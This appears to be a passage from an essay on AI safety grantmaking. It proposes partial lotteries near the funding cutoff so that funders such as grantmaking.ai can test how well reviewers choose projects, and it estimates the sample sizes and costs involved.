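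Outsiders could learn far more than the acceptance rate shows if funders published how many declined projects they would have backed with more money, and how many they had not properly assessed. The closest figure to this for a recent AI safety round is the 58 endorsed projects that apparently got nothing from grantmaking.ai.

### A lottery as a test

None of these results compares the projects a funder chose with similar ones it declined. A partial lottery could provide that comparison. Fang and his colleagues proposed one for medical research to save reviewers' time, but an AI safety funder could use it to measure its own judgement.

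If grantmaking.ai had drawn its 33 winners at random from the 91 endorsed projects, the winners and the other 58 would have been alike on average, and any later difference between them would have come from the grants or from luck. With groups that small, luck could move the difference in success rates by about 21 percentage points either way, so only a large effect would be detectable. Some of the 58 would also have found money elsewhere, which would have narrowed the difference.

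Testing whether reviewers miss good projects requires a different sample, drawn at random from the applications that the organisers neither screened out nor endorsed. The round left 347 of these, assuming no application was both screened out and endorsed. Funding 20 of them would cost about $606,000. If those 20 did as well as the reviewers' favourites, the reviewers' choices would be adding little. But a sample of 20 would provide almost no information about rare successes.

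A funder would lose little by funding some lower-ranked proposals near the cutoff, where reviewers' rankings are least reliable. In the selection model, a funder's 91st to 100th choices include about three of the 100 best projects. If the funder kept its first 90 choices and drew the last ten at random from those it had ranked 91st to 200th, those ten would include between two and three on average. The funder would lose less than one strong project on average, and could begin to measure how much its rankings improve its choices.

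Before the random draw, the funder should remove anything it thinks could do serious harm. It should also allow each team only one entry, or applicants will split their plans to improve their odds. A large shared platform could gather enough cases fastest. One percent of Lightcone Commons' $45 million would pay for about 15 random grants of $30,000 in one round, or 150 over ten such rounds.
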